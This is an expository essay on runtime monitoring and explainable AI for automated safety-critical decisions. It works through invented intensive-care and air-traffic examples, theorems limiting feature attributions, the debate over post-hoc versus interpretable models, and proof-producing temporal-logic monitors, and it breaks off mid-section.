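# Whether explanations of automated decisions can be built into monitoring systems

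## Monitors, explanations and what it means to validate a decision

A runtime monitor is a separate piece of software that observes an automated system while it works and reports whether its behaviour keeps to a stated rule or to known patterns. Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a different field, whose methods try to make the output of complicated models intelligible to people. Both are relevant when an automated decision can injure someone and a person has to judge it. A monitor can raise an alarm without giving a reason, and an XAI method can give a reason for a decision without checking it against any rule. "Explanation" and "validate" each have more than one meaning, and the meaning chosen partly determines whether one piece of software can do both jobs and whether the person on duty has time to use the result.

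### What a monitor does

A monitor checks a trace, which is a time-stamped record of events, against a specification, which is a rule that an engineer writes in a language with an exact meaning. For a point in the trace, the monitor outputs a verdict, such as "satisfied" or "violated". Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, contrasts this with model checking, which uses a model of the system to explore every possible execution in advance. Monitoring doesn't need a model, so engineers can attach a monitor to a system whose inner workings nobody can inspect.

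The following case is invented. In an intensive care unit, an automatic controller adjusts the dose of a drug that raises blood pressure. The rule is that every increase must follow a low-pressure reading within the previous five minutes. In temporal logic, a family of formal languages for rules about the order and timing of events, an engineer could write it as

G (increase → P≤5 low)

where G means "at every point of the trace", the arrow means "if ... then", and P≤5 means "at some point in the last five minutes". One stretch of the trace looks like this:

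| Minute | Event | Verdict at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Pressure reading: low | satisfied |
| 16 | Pressure reading: not low | satisfied |
| 19 | Pressure reading: not low | satisfied |
| 20 | Controller increases the drug | violated |

Only an increase can break the rule, so the first three events pass. For the increase at minute 20, the window starts at minute 15. Neither reading in the window is low, and the low reading at minute 12 came before it.

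This rule depends only on past events, so the monitor can settle it the moment the dose changes, but many rules depend on what happens later. *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (Luvini, Longo and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for the radio exchanges between air traffic controllers and pilots. Under one of its rules, a pilot has thirty seconds to repeat a descent instruction back. If the pilot hasn't replied after ten seconds, the rule has been neither kept nor broken, and the verdict is "inconclusive" until the deadline passes. Bollig constructs two small systems that are harder to monitor. In one, a fault never leaves a sign that an observer could see. In the other, the sign always appears eventually, but there is no upper limit on the delay. A monitor for the second system would be good enough for an investigator but might be useless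 to anyone who has to intervene.

A verdict is also exact only for the inputs the monitor receives. Luvini and colleagues tested their monitor's logic on 1,495 synthetic situations with known verdicts, and it got every one right. They then ran the whole system, including speech recognition and a language model that turns transcripts into events, on three hours of recorded traffic in which they had found 12 violations by hand. Their best version had a recall of 0.92 and a precision of 0.79, which works out to 11 violations found and about three false alarms. With a different language model, it found as few as four. Most of the errors therefore probably arise while the software is building the trace, before the logic is applied. The blood-pressure monitor has the same weakness. If the network had dropped a low reading at minute 17, the verdict would still be "violated".

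The specification can be wrong too. In *Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems*, Schwenger (2020) describes how developers test one. They mark the moments in a recorded trace where they expect an alarm, run the specification over the trace and compare the results. Most mismatches come from a design error or from people reading the same rule differently. In *Combining Runtime Monitoring and Machine Learning with Human Feedback*, Lukina (2023) points out that a monitor may also fail to recognise anything beyond its specification. The invented rule limits when the controller may increase the drug but not by how much, so a tenfold increase two minutes after a low reading would pass.

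### Kinds of explanation

*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) acknowledges that engineers have no easily reusable definition of what makes an autonomous system explainable. They do have families of explanation methods, and McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) survey the main ones in *Artificial intelligence explainability*.

A feature attribution gives each input a number for its share in the output. One popular method, LIME, slightly changes the inputs of a single case, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. SHAP uses a method from game theory that treats the inputs as players and the output as winnings to divide among them. The number of calculations needed for an exact division grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so in practice the software approximates it. For images, a saliency map similarly measures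 how sensitive the output is to each pixel, and usually appears as a heat map over the picture. A counterfactual shows a similar case that would have had a different outcome, ideally the one with the smallest change.

All of these are post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the decision without changing the system that made it. The alternative is an inherently interpretable model, such as a small decision tree, which a person can read directly. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems* (2021), a literature review, found post-hoc methods considerably more popular among researchers.

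The difference matters because of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what the system actually computed. Faithfulness is rarely in doubt with a decision tree, since the path through the tree is the computation, but a post-hoc explanation can differ from the computation. McDermid and colleagues stress that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes a decision without justifying it. A large weight on an input means that the input helped the model score well in training, but the developers still have to answer for whether the model should use it.

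A monitor can also have a built-in explanation, which it produces while reaching its verdict, so that nobody can have the verdict without it. The air traffic monitor comes close, because to find that a rule of the form "at every point ..." has failed, it must find a point where the rule fails, and it returns that point with the facts that held there. Luvini and colleagues replayed the 2002 mid-air collision at Überlingen from the official investigation report. At 21:34:56, one aircraft was descending on the controller's instruction when its collision-avoidance system ordered a climb. The monitor confirmed the violation at 21:35:01, when the five seconds allowed for a response had run out, and linked it to the order and the observed descent.

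This explanation is rather thin. When a rule is broken because something did not happen, such as a reply that was never sent, the facts at a single point do not show that it was absent from the whole window. The reader has to take that on trust or search the trace. A proof tree, which is a step-by-step derivation from the recorded events up to the whole rule, would show the absence.

### Why the controller acted and why the alarm sounded

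If the monitor in the intensive care unit raises an alarm without a message, the nurse learns only that something broke the rule at minute 20. Schwenger's monitoring language lets an engineer attach a fixed message to each alarm, so the screen might also show "Drug increased without a recent low reading". This message identifies the rule, but the nurse still can't tell whether there was never a low reading, the low reading came too early, or part of the record is missing. The nurse might respond differently in each case.

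Now suppose the screen shows a feature attribution instead. In this example, also invented, the reading at minute 12 has a share of 0.7 in the decision to increase, the reading at minute 16 a share of 0.2 and the reading at minute 19 a share of 0.1. The nurse learns that an old reading contributed most to the decision. The attribution doesn't include the five-minute rule, because the rule belongs to the monitor and is not an input to the controller. A nurse who knows the rule could subtract 12 from 20 and spot the problem. But the attribution could just as easily reassure the nurse, because a low reading led to more of a drug that raises blood pressure, as a clinician would hope. Timing is a particular difficulty for attributions, since *An Overview on the Explainability of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jha, 2021) reports that highlighting important inputs represents continuous behaviour over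 time poorly.

The bare alarm and the attribution answer different questions. One is why the controller increased the dose, and the other is why the monitor raised an alarm. Counterfactuals make the difference easy to see. For the decision, the counterfactual might be that the controller would have left the dose alone if the reading at minute 12 had been normal. For the alarm, it is that the increase would have complied with the rule if the reading at minute 16 or minute 19 had been low. A nurse could know either of these without knowing the other.

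People confuse explanations of an alarm with explanations of a decision partly because both are called explainability. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) discusses monitors that flag inputs unlike the data a model learned from, and the explanation it calls for is also an explanation of the flag. Which explanation is useful as evidence depends on the question. An explanation of the alarm can be exact, because the rule has an exact meaning and can be checked against the trace, but it can establish only that the controller broke the rule. The patient may have needed the drug anyway. An explanation of the decision bears more directly on whether the dose was sensible, but it is much harder to verify.

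### Before use, at the bedside and after harm

Validating a decision or a system means establishing that it is fit to be acted on in its setting. This covers at least three jobs, done by different people at different times. McDermid and colleagues match regulators with explanations before deployment, expert users with explanations at the moment of the decision, and accident investigators with explanations after the incident. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, makes a similar distinction in its concept paper on AI, which puts explainability for development and for analysis after operations under AI assurance, and explainability during operations under human factors.

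Someone who approves a system before use has to judge its behaviour over all the patients it will be used on, and an explanation of one decision is little help with that. The approver needs a global explanation, meaning an account of the model as a whole, and evidence that the account is correct. McDermid and colleagues give an example of what a global explanation can add. Two neural networks predicted whether intensive-care patients were ready to come off a ventilator, and each was right about 87% of the time. Attributions showed that one gave almost no weight to age, gender or ethnicity and relied on measurements a clinician would consider, while the other gave more weight to age and gender. That difference is a good reason to ask the developers some questions, though McDermid and colleagues warn against concluding that the first network is less biased. *White Paper Machine Learning in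 Certified Systems* (2021) reported that concrete methods for producing evidence that an explanation is right were still lacking. If the system includes a monitor, the approver has to examine the monitor's specification as well.

At minute 20, the nurse has one decision to accept or stop. An explanation is useful if it helps the nurse tell a good increase from a bad one, arrives before the dose takes effect, and refers to things the nurse can check. "Last low reading at minute 12; readings at 16 and 19 not low" meets the last condition, because the nurse can look at the chart and then at the patient. Clinicians already have to make such checks. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) says staff must reconcile sepsis forecasts with bedside observations and the patient's history to avoid alarm fatigue. But a plausible explanation might worsen overreliance, which means accepting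 automated advice when it is wrong.

The need for speed also limits live monitoring. The attributions for the ventilator networks took one to two minutes to compute on a modest computer. In the air traffic study, the researchers kept the most accurate language model for analysing recordings and chose a faster one for live use, which caught about eight of the 12 violations and raised six false alarms (a recall of 0.67 and a precision of 0.57). Researchers also disagree about whether explanations help in the moment. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) argues that they can help a backup driver notice a malfunction and intervene. McDermid and colleagues doubt that drivers would find them useful in practice and see more value in explanations for analysing incidents.

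An investigator has more time and less tolerance for approximation. If the patient comes to harm, the investigator needs to know what the controller computed at minute 20, what the monitor reported, what reached the nurse, and which change would have prevented the outcome. A faithful explanation and a good record matter more here than ease of reading. A monitor can improve the record. Schwenger recommends logging the intermediate results behind each verdict, because a machine often cannot store all its raw data and the monitor has already extracted the part that bears on safety.

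### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Before anyone builds a display, proofs and arguments can establish whether a post-hoc explanation is the right sort of thing to support these jobs. Formal constructions show whether a monitor can return a reason with every verdict, and measurements of their running time and memory show whether it can do so while the system is live. None of these methods tests the people who use the monitor, such as nurses. Tests of displays show whether people can read a formal rule or a proof on a screen, but a reader who understands the display may still make the wrong decision. Experiments on people test whether an explanation leads experts to accept good advice and reject bad advice, including under time pressure, though participants usually know that no lives are at stake. Official rules show what authorities ask of an explanation. Records of monitors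 in service show what happened when the alarms were real, but they rarely show what the same staff would have done without the monitor.

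## Proofs and arguments about post-hoc explanations

If a nurse learns that a controller raised a drug's dose because the patient's blood pressure was low, the nurse will probably expect the increases to stop once the pressure recovers. Computer scientists have proved that many post-hoc explanations cannot support that kind of prediction, at least without further knowledge of the model. Researchers disagree about how much this matters, and some think a thoroughly tested system doesn't need an explanation.

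### The Shapley attribution

SHAP, the attribution method that comes from game theory, computes Shapley values. The software starts from a baseline, meaning a typical or neutral input, and switches the features one at a time from their baseline values to their actual values. Each switch changes the output by some amount, which can depend on the features that have already switched. The Shapley value of a feature is the average of its changes over all possible orders. For a model with d features, the value for feature j is

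φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out j. The term v(S) is the output when the features in S have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before j. SHAP usually averages over reference data instead of using a single baseline.

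In another invented case, a controller receives two signals and raises the dose by a number of steps computed from them. The signal x₁ is 1 when blood pressure is low, x₂ is 1 when urine output is low, and each is 0 when the measurement is normal. One manufacturer's controller computes the number of steps as f = x₁ + x₂, and another's computes it as g = 2·x₁·x₂.

| Blood pressure | Urine output | Increase under f | Increase under g |
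|---|---|---|---|
| normal | normal | 0 | 0 |
| low | normal | 1 | 0 |
| normal | low | 1 | 0 |
| low | low | 2 | 2 |

The patient has low blood pressure and low urine output, and the baseline is a patient with neither. Under f, switching blood pressure to low adds one step whether it is switched first or last, so its Shapley value is (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Under g, switching it first adds nothing and switching it last adds two steps, so its value is (0 + 2)/2 = 1. The same sums apply to urine output, so both controllers have the attributions (1, 1).

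They also made the same decision, to raise the dose by two steps. But if the blood pressure recovers while urine output stays low, f raises the dose by another step and g leaves it unchanged. A nurse who has only the decision and the attributions can't tell which will happen.

### What an attribution cannot settle

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that every attribution method that is both complete and linear has this problem. A method is complete if the attributions add up to the difference between the actual output and the average output over the baseline, as 1 + 1 = 2 − 0 in the example. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Integrated gradients averages the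 output's rate of change along a straight path from the baseline to the input, and it also gives (1, 1) for both controllers.

People use these numbers to answer questions about nearby inputs. A loan applicant may want to know whether raising or lowering some figure would lead to a better result, which researchers call recourse. A hospital may want to know whether a model that reads X-rays depends on a spurious feature, such as a watermark in the corner. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival.

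The central theorem concerns a window around the input in question. For any model behaviour inside that window and any number, some model behaves that way inside the window and has that number as its attribution.

The proof is easiest to follow for a model that depends on a single feature. Completeness then requires the feature's attribution to equal the model's output for the input minus its average output over the baseline. If the output for a patient is 3 and the average is 1, the attribution is 2. If the model instead gave higher outputs for very different patients, so that the average was 4, the attribution would be −1, even though the outputs for this patient and similar patients would be the same. Linearity extends the argument to models with more features, because a feature that doesn't interact with the others gets the same attribution as it would in a model with no other features.

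So for any two behaviours that a user wants to tell apart, such as an output that rises with blood pressure and one that falls, there are two models that behave in these opposite ways and have the same attribution. A user who relies on the attribution alone must treat the two models alike. If the user answers "rising" with probability p, the chance of being right is p for the rising model and 1 − p for the falling one. The two chances always add up to 1, as they would for someone who tossed a coin without looking at the attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues state this as

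specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where the two terms are the user's lowest chances of a correct answer over all models of one kind and over all models of the other. A positive attribution therefore doesn't guarantee that raising a feature will raise the output, and a zero attribution doesn't guarantee that the output ignores the feature.

The theorem's conditions are mild. The feature must be continuous or take more than a few values, and some of the baseline must lie outside the window, though a single training example there is enough. The family of possible models must also include functions made of a few straight pieces, which neural networks of reasonable size can represent. The theorem does not cover linear models, which attributions describe correctly.

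The theorem also doesn't apply to a plain gradient, the output's rate of change at the exact input, because a gradient doesn't use a baseline. If the two signals could vary continuously, the gradient at the patient's values would be (1, 1) for f and (2, 2) for g, so it would distinguish the two controllers, which SHAP cannot do. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that gradients reliably show whether the output responds to a feature if the change in the feature is small enough.

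### When an explanation carries information

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) extended the inquiry to gradients, counterfactuals and anchors as well as SHAP. An anchor is a rule such as "blood pressure below one level and urine output below another". Most cases that fit the rule get the same decision as the case being explained.

Their definition begins with a family F of functions, which represents everything the recipient considers possible before seeing the explanation. Once the recipient knows the model's output for the case, only the functions with the same output remain, and these form the set F_predict. Once the recipient also knows the explanation, only the functions that share both the output and the explanation remain, and these form F_explain. The explanation is non-trivial if it rules out at least one function. It is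 informative if

Rₙ(F_explain) < Rₙ(F_predict)

Here Rₙ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of functions can fit pure noise. It is calculated by drawing n random inputs, labeling each +1 or −1 by coin toss, finding the function in the family that best fits the labels, and averaging the quality of the fit over many draws. If a family can fit any labels, knowing that the model belongs to it reveals almost nothing about what the model will do. An informative explanation leaves a family that fits noise less well than the family before the explanation.

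If a recipient knew that the controller was either f or g, the SHAP explanation (1, 1) would be trivial because it rules out neither, while the gradient would leave one candidate. Günther and colleagues also consider an "explanation" that repeats the output. It is perfectly faithful, because it describes exactly what the model computed, but it is trivial for every family of functions, so faithfulness is not enough to make an explanation useful.

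The main result is that popular methods are uninformative when the family is large. Gradients are uninformative over all differentiable functions with bounded outputs. SHAP, anchors that allow exceptions, and the counterfactuals that standard software finds are uninformative over decision trees of unlimited depth. The proof for SHAP uses the fact that a patient's Shapley values depend only on the average output and on the outputs for inputs that share at least one value with the patient. A very deep tree can put each of the n random inputs into a region so small that it contains no input sharing a value with the patient, and can still have any required average output. It can therefore match every coin toss without changing the patient's Shapley values. Günther and colleagues assume that the software computes every explanation exactly, so better approximations would not help. They state that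 collecting more uninformative explanations would not help either.

Explanations become informative again if the recipient knows that the decision function is simple. SHAP is informative for trees of limited depth if n is large enough. Gradients are informative for functions whose slope is bounded and cannot change abruptly. A bound on the slope alone is not enough, because the output could rise gently at the patient's exact values and start to fall immediately beside them.

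An explanation can also be informative about a complicated function if it is locally stable. A locally stable explanation comes with a radius r, a number δ, and a guarantee that the explanations for any two inputs within r of the patient differ by at most δ times the distance between those inputs. Günther and colleagues proved that stable gradients are informative over all differentiable functions with bounded slopes, whereas ordinary gradients are not.

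Anchors without exceptions are informative even for trees of unlimited depth, because they establish the model's decision for every input in a region. A counterfactual has the same advantage if it is provably the closest input with a different decision, since every input closer to the patient must then get the same decision as the patient. Standard software only searches for a close counterfactual and may miss a closer one. Formally verified explanations are meant to rule this out.

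These results are consistent with the success of gradients in the theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues. A gradient is correct for small enough changes, but for a complicated function nobody knows how small the changes must be. Günther and colleagues give the example of a straight line with tiny, steep ripples. The gradient at any point mostly measures the ripple and can have the opposite sign to the line's overall slope.

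### Worst cases and trained models

The theorems concern what could happen within a family of models. A trained network is one member of that family, selected by training to fit real data, and it could behave much better than the models in the proofs. Bilodeau and colleagues investigated this in two ways.

One approach was to calculate an average instead of a worst case. The calculation used very simple models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn from a bell curve, and compared the sign of the attribution at x = 1 with that of the true slope. For a broad range of baselines, the signs disagreed between a quarter and a half of the time.

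Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 test cases from each dataset, they moved individual features up and down by as much as 10% of their range and checked whether the attributions predicted how the network responded. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the input, did much better on some of the tables, but no method did well on the images. They suspect that networks trained on tables are often quite simple. If so, a controller that works from a few bedside readings may be easier to explain than one that reads scans. However, their tables covered subjects such as wine, chess and credit, and none recorded a patient's condition over time.

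It is harder to judge how closely the classes of models in Günther and colleagues' proofs match the models used in practice. Their definition determines whether an explanation carries any information but not how much, so an explanation could meet it and still be nearly useless. But they also cite work on accurate image classifiers whose outputs curve only gradually, so some useful models may be simple enough for explanations to be informative. A developer who could prove that a medical controller's outputs are limited in this way would have answered much of the objection. Without that proof, a recipient has to assume that the controller may belong to the larger class.

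There is a more direct way to find out how a model responds to a feature, which is to change the feature and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues proved a guarantee for this approach. Suppose that the output can't change faster than a known rate L, that the feature may move by up to δ, and that only changes in the output of at least ε matter. After n random queries, a tester will have detected a dependence on the feature with probability

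1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and will never report a dependence that doesn't exist. With L = 1, δ = 5% and ε = 1%, five queries give a probability of about 92%. The cost rises exponentially with the number of features that the tester varies together, and for ten features Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 queries for a probability just over 90%.

This affects the comparison of two ventilator networks in McDermid and colleagues' survey. Attributions showed that one network gave almost no weight to gender. If the attribution method was complete and linear, a near-zero weight for one patient would not establish that gender had no effect on that patient's prediction. Near-zero weights across many patients are better evidence, but changing the recorded gender and checking whether the prediction changed would be more convincing.

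### When the provider and the receiver want different things

The proofs assume that whoever supplies the explanation is honest. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) ask what happens when the supplier has something to lose. They call a setting cooperative if everyone involved wants the same thing, as when developers debug their own model. A setting is adversarial if interests conflict, as when a bank has refused a loan and the applicant suspects discrimination. In that case, the bank has a reason to prefer whichever explanation is hardest to contest.

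Whoever supplies an explanation has many to choose from, because a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision. The controller g shows how easy it is to choose a convenient one. Suppose that the low blood pressure reading came from a faulty sensor, and that the sensor's manufacturer also supplies the explanation. With a healthy patient as the baseline, blood pressure and urine output each get an attribution of 1. The company could instead choose a baseline with low blood pressure and normal urine output, and argue that this is typical of patients on the ward. Blood pressure would then get 0, because it is the same in the baseline and the patient, and urine output would get 2. The explanation would attribute nothing to the faulty reading, even though the arithmetic is correct and the baseline is defensible.

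Bordt and colleagues show the same freedom on public datasets. For one person and one model, four explanation methods gave markedly different attributions. SHAP put a lot of weight on the first feature, while another method put most on the ninth. In a credit dataset with 20 features, every individual had more than 100 different counterfactuals. The provider can also change the explanation by changing the model. On a diabetes dataset, a linear model and a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations differed for a patient for whom they made the same prediction. On breast cancer data, the explanations for a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those for the same classifier trained on random labels.

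None of this is evidence that companies do manipulate explanations. An authority could also remove some of their freedom by fixing the method, its settings and the reference data in advance. Dictating the exact shape of the model would be much harder, because many models solve the same problem about equally well.

Bordt and colleagues argue that an outside examiner needs permission to run the model on inputs of the examiner's choice even for the most basic check, which is whether an explanation has anything to do with the model. An examiner with that permission can test the decisions directly and doesn't need the provider's explanations. Full access to the source code and training data doesn't change this, because there is still no correct explanation to compare with the provider's. The argument seems sound where such access exists, but it doesn't help a patient or a nurse who receives an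 explanation and can't run the model.

Bordt and colleagues describe medical diagnosis as only partly cooperative. A company that builds a system for detecting skin cancer wants its explanations to help the doctors who use it. But the company also wants the regulator's approval, and interests can change over the life of a system. If a patient is harmed, the company may want to avoid blame, so an explanation designed to help a nurse could become evidence in a dispute.

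### The case for models that people can read

If a separate method can't reliably explain a complicated model, developers could use a model that doesn't need one. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that they should design models to be interpretable from the start, because attempts to explain opaque models are likely to perpetuate bad practice and could cause catastrophic harm. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) makes the same recommendation, partly because the field grew up around low-stakes tasks, such as recognising handwriting and placing advertisements, where a few errors hardly matter. According to the article, most people who use machine learning never try to make an interpretable model, and many rely on opaque ones for high-stakes decisions. In one of its examples, Google replaced the official air quality index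 with an outside company's proprietary model during the 2018 California wildfires.

Rudin's best-known argument against post-hoc explanations is a dilemma. She argues that an explanation completely faithful to the model would equal the model, making the original unnecessary, while any other explanation must be wrong somewhere. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) quotes this argument and replies to it. Rudin also objects that a saliency map shows which parts of an input a network focuses on, but not what the network does with them.

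The dilemma is a strong objection to explanations meant to replace a whole model with a simpler one, but it is weaker against those that cover only part of the model. An anchor without exceptions, for example, is much smaller than the model it describes and still entirely accurate within its region. But such explanations are hard to produce. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) cites proofs that finding explanations that are both interpretable and faithful is computationally intractable for most non-trivial models.

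Other critics say that post-hoc explanations give only the appearance of understanding. Hatherley and colleagues report that Babic and colleagues (2021) called them "fool's gold" and the understanding they provide "ersatz", on the ground that they are rationalisations. They also cite an experiment, similar to the breast cancer example, in which explanation methods produced reassuring results for models that had never been trained. This is a serious problem for anyone who judges an explanation by whether it looks sensible, because a plausible explanation of a useless model removes a reason for doubt and is therefore worse than none.

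Whether Rudin's alternative is available depends on the task. A controller that uses a handful of readings could well be a small decision tree. Hatherley and colleagues note that transparent models can struggle to match the accuracy of opaque ones, and where they fall short, a hospital would have to weigh the additional errors against the benefit of being able to read the model. In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) agrees with Rudin's criticisms but thinks that large language models have made her remedy unavailable in many domains, since nobody can replace a language model with a decision tree. The air traffic monitor of Luvini and colleagues, for example, has readable rules but relies on a language model to turn speech into events.

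Leonelli proposes keeping the language model but taking the decision away from it. The language model reads the documents and suggests values for a fixed list of variables. A Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with stated probabilities for how each depends on the others, then computes the result from those values. Experts write the network in advance, so anyone who disputes the result can point to the variable or dependency they think is wrong. The design is conceptual and is illustrated with a benefits claim. Leonelli identifies the translation from language into variables as its least certain part. A mistake in that translation could give the network the wrong facts about a case, even if its reasoning is sound.

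### Partial explanations and human experts

Hatherley and colleagues accept that post-hoc explanations are approximations but deny that this makes them useless. They mainly compare these explanations with the ones people give. A consultant's explanation of a diagnosis often doesn't match the mental process that led to it, but patients and other clinicians rely on it anyway. Hatherley and colleagues see no reason to hold software to a higher standard.

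They claim several benefits. A doctor may gain a functional understanding of a system, meaning that the doctor can predict how its output would change if the inputs changed. Explanations may also make teams of doctors and software more accurate, a claim they support with experiments on radiologists. Finally, an explanation may help doctors justify their own decisions, particularly when they combine it with information about who built the system, what data the developers used and how well it performs. The experiments are separate from the argument because they measure effects on particular users with particular systems.

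The theorems directly challenge the defence's claim about functional understanding, which is the ability to predict how an output will change. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that SHAP can't guarantee this ability for rich models. Both positions can be right, because users might predict well with the models they actually meet, but then the benefit depends on the model and someone has to check it for each one. A doctor who had seen (1, 1) for the controller f many times, and had learned to predict it, would be misled on the first day with g.

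The comparison with human experts also has limits. Bordt and colleagues point out that people learn to trust an expert's explanations over a long relationship, in which they can test the explanations and the expert has a reputation to protect. A single explanation from software offers neither safeguard. Oh replies that researchers can systematically examine software's internal states, which nobody can do with a consultant's mind. Researchers with access and time can do this, but the nurse is much less able to.

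Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge another difficulty in a footnote. A manager rejects a proposal and blames the budget, when the real reason is a fear of losing influence. Lack of money may be a good justification, but it is a poor guide to action, because the manager would still refuse if the money were available. Similarly, a screen might show low blood pressure as the reason for a dose increase when the controller was responding mainly to something else. The dose might be right, but treating the blood pressure wouldn't stop the increases.

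Oh's defence is narrower and, within its limits, more convincing. It concerns scientific research, where explanations can suggest hypotheses. Oh argues that scientists have always learned from simplified models and can do so here if they state where the simplification ends and test what it suggests. In the main example, Klein and colleagues (2024) trained models to recognise type 2 diabetes in images of pancreatic tissue. Explanations of the models highlighted fat cells near the islets, the clusters of cells that produce insulin. The researchers then measured the distances and found that the islets were significantly closer to fat cells in people with diabetes, after allowing for age, sex and body mass index. The evidence for the finding came from these measurements, so it would stand even if the explanation were quite inaccurate. Oh concedes that this is a single case and that the paper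 offers no measurable criterion for when a simplification is good enough.

### Tested reliability

According to Hatherley and colleagues, Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue for validating a system without any explanation. They hold that information about a system's reliability and performance can justify a doctor in accepting or overriding its output. Regulators similarly may approve a drug based on trial results before anyone fully understands how it works.

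The philosophical basis is reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even when the believer can't describe the process. Oh summarises Durán's version for computer systems. In this version, signs of reliability include sound design and maintenance, the use of established scientific theory, assessment by experts, and acceptance by the scientific communities that use the results, so test scores are only part of the evidence.

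An important strength of this view is that it addresses what matters most to patients, how often the system is right, which an explanation can't tell them. An explanation may also distract people from a bad record. But reliability is hard to demonstrate when errors are rare and serious. By a standard statistical rule, a tester who finds no errors in n independent cases can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/n. To support a claim of fewer than one fatal error in 10,000 decisions, the tester needs about 30,000 decisions without a fatal error, all on patients like those who will receive the treatment. A hospital with different patients, or an update to the software, would weaken the claim.

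### Approval, the bedside and the investigation

For someone who has to approve the blood-pressure controller, a trial is better evidence than any number of local explanations. Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine current post-hoc methods being appropriate for auditing, regulation or high-risk uses unless the developer also shows that the function is simple or the explanations are stable. An interpretable model, however, lets the approver examine cases the trial left out. If a decision tree has a branch for children and the trial included no children, the approver can read the branch and ask a paediatrician about it. The approver could run an opaque controller on artificial records of children, but would learn only what it does with those records. In either case the approver should choose the tests, because the manufacturer's interests differ from the public's.

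The nurse has the different problem of recognising a wrong increase. If trials show that 99 out of 100 increases are correct, the nurse has good reason to trust the controller in general but no way to tell which increase is wrong. An attribution can leave the most practical question open, as f and g show. The hospital could get a better answer by running the controller again with one value changed. If the screen showed the result for normal blood pressure and low urine output, the nurse would see an increase of one step under f and no increase under g. This takes a single query and is exact for that input. The nurse would still have to judge whether the patient needed the drug, as with a decision tree. Experiments would have to test whether a less exact explanation also helps the nurse catch a wrong increase, because the theorems do not cover how people use explanations.

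An investigator has to explain one dose increase that has already happened, so the controller's average performance is mostly irrelevant. The interests of the manufacturer, the hospital and the patient's family may now be openly opposed, which gives the investigator good reason to set aside the manufacturer's attributions. A post-hoc explanation could still suggest ideas to test, as Oh describes. If it points to a faulty sensor, the investigator can replace that sensor's reading and see whether the controller still raises the dose. If the controller were a decision tree, the investigator could follow the path directly. Both approaches work only if the hospital has kept the exact version of the controller that was running at the time and the exact inputs it received.

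## Monitors that return a proof with each verdict

An attribution can leave a nurse guessing because many different controllers would produce the same numbers. A monitor can avoid this for its own verdicts by deriving each one step by step from the recorded events and returning the whole derivation. Several existing monitors do this. They are fast enough for live use with simple rules, but one could barely keep up with a complicated rule about logins.

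### The meaning of "once" and "since"

Metric temporal logic is temporal logic with time limits. Its formulas refer to time-points, which are the numbered entries of a trace. Time-point i has a time-stamp τᵢ and contains the events the system recorded at that moment. The trace from the intensive care unit has four time-points, at minutes 12, 16, 19 and 20. Minute 17 has no entry, so the monitor checks nothing then.

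The five-minute rule uses the operator "once". The formula P≤5 φ, where φ stands for any formula, holds at time-point i if

φ holds at some time-point j ≤ i with τᵢ − τⱼ ≤ 5

The operator "since" adds a condition on what happened afterwards. The formula φ S≤5 ψ holds at i if

ψ holds at some time-point j ≤ i with τᵢ − τⱼ ≤ 5, and φ holds at every time-point after j, up to and including i

A hospital might want to forbid an increase if the patient's pressure has reached its target after the low reading. The engineer could then require ¬target S≤5 low, where ¬ means "not". The formula holds if there was a low reading in the last five minutes and the pressure has not reached its target since.

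In 2023, Lima, Herasimau and colleagues, in *Explainable Online Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic*, turned definitions like these into rules of proof. Every operator has rules for proving that a formula holds and separate rules for proving that it fails. For windows that reach up to the present, they amount to this:

| Formula | To prove that it holds at i | To prove that it fails at i |
|---|---|---|
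| an event, such as low | find the event in the record at i | check that the record at i does not contain it |
| ¬φ | prove that φ fails at i | prove that φ holds at i |
| φ → ψ | prove that φ fails at i, or that ψ holds at i | prove that φ holds at i and ψ fails at i |
| P≤5 φ | prove that φ holds at one time-point in the window | prove that φ fails at every time-point in the window |
| φ S≤5 ψ | prove that ψ holds at one time-point in the window and φ holds at every later one | prove that ψ fails at every time-point in the window, or that φ fails at one of them and ψ fails there and at every later one |

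A "since" formula fails if there was no low reading in the window, or if the pressure reached its target and no low reading has come since. Another rule covers windows that end before the present, such as "between five and ten minutes ago". Near the start of a trace, such a window lies before the first entry, so it is empty and the formula fails.

Lima and colleagues proved that these rules match the definitions exactly:

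i ⊢⁺ φ if and only if i ⊨ φ

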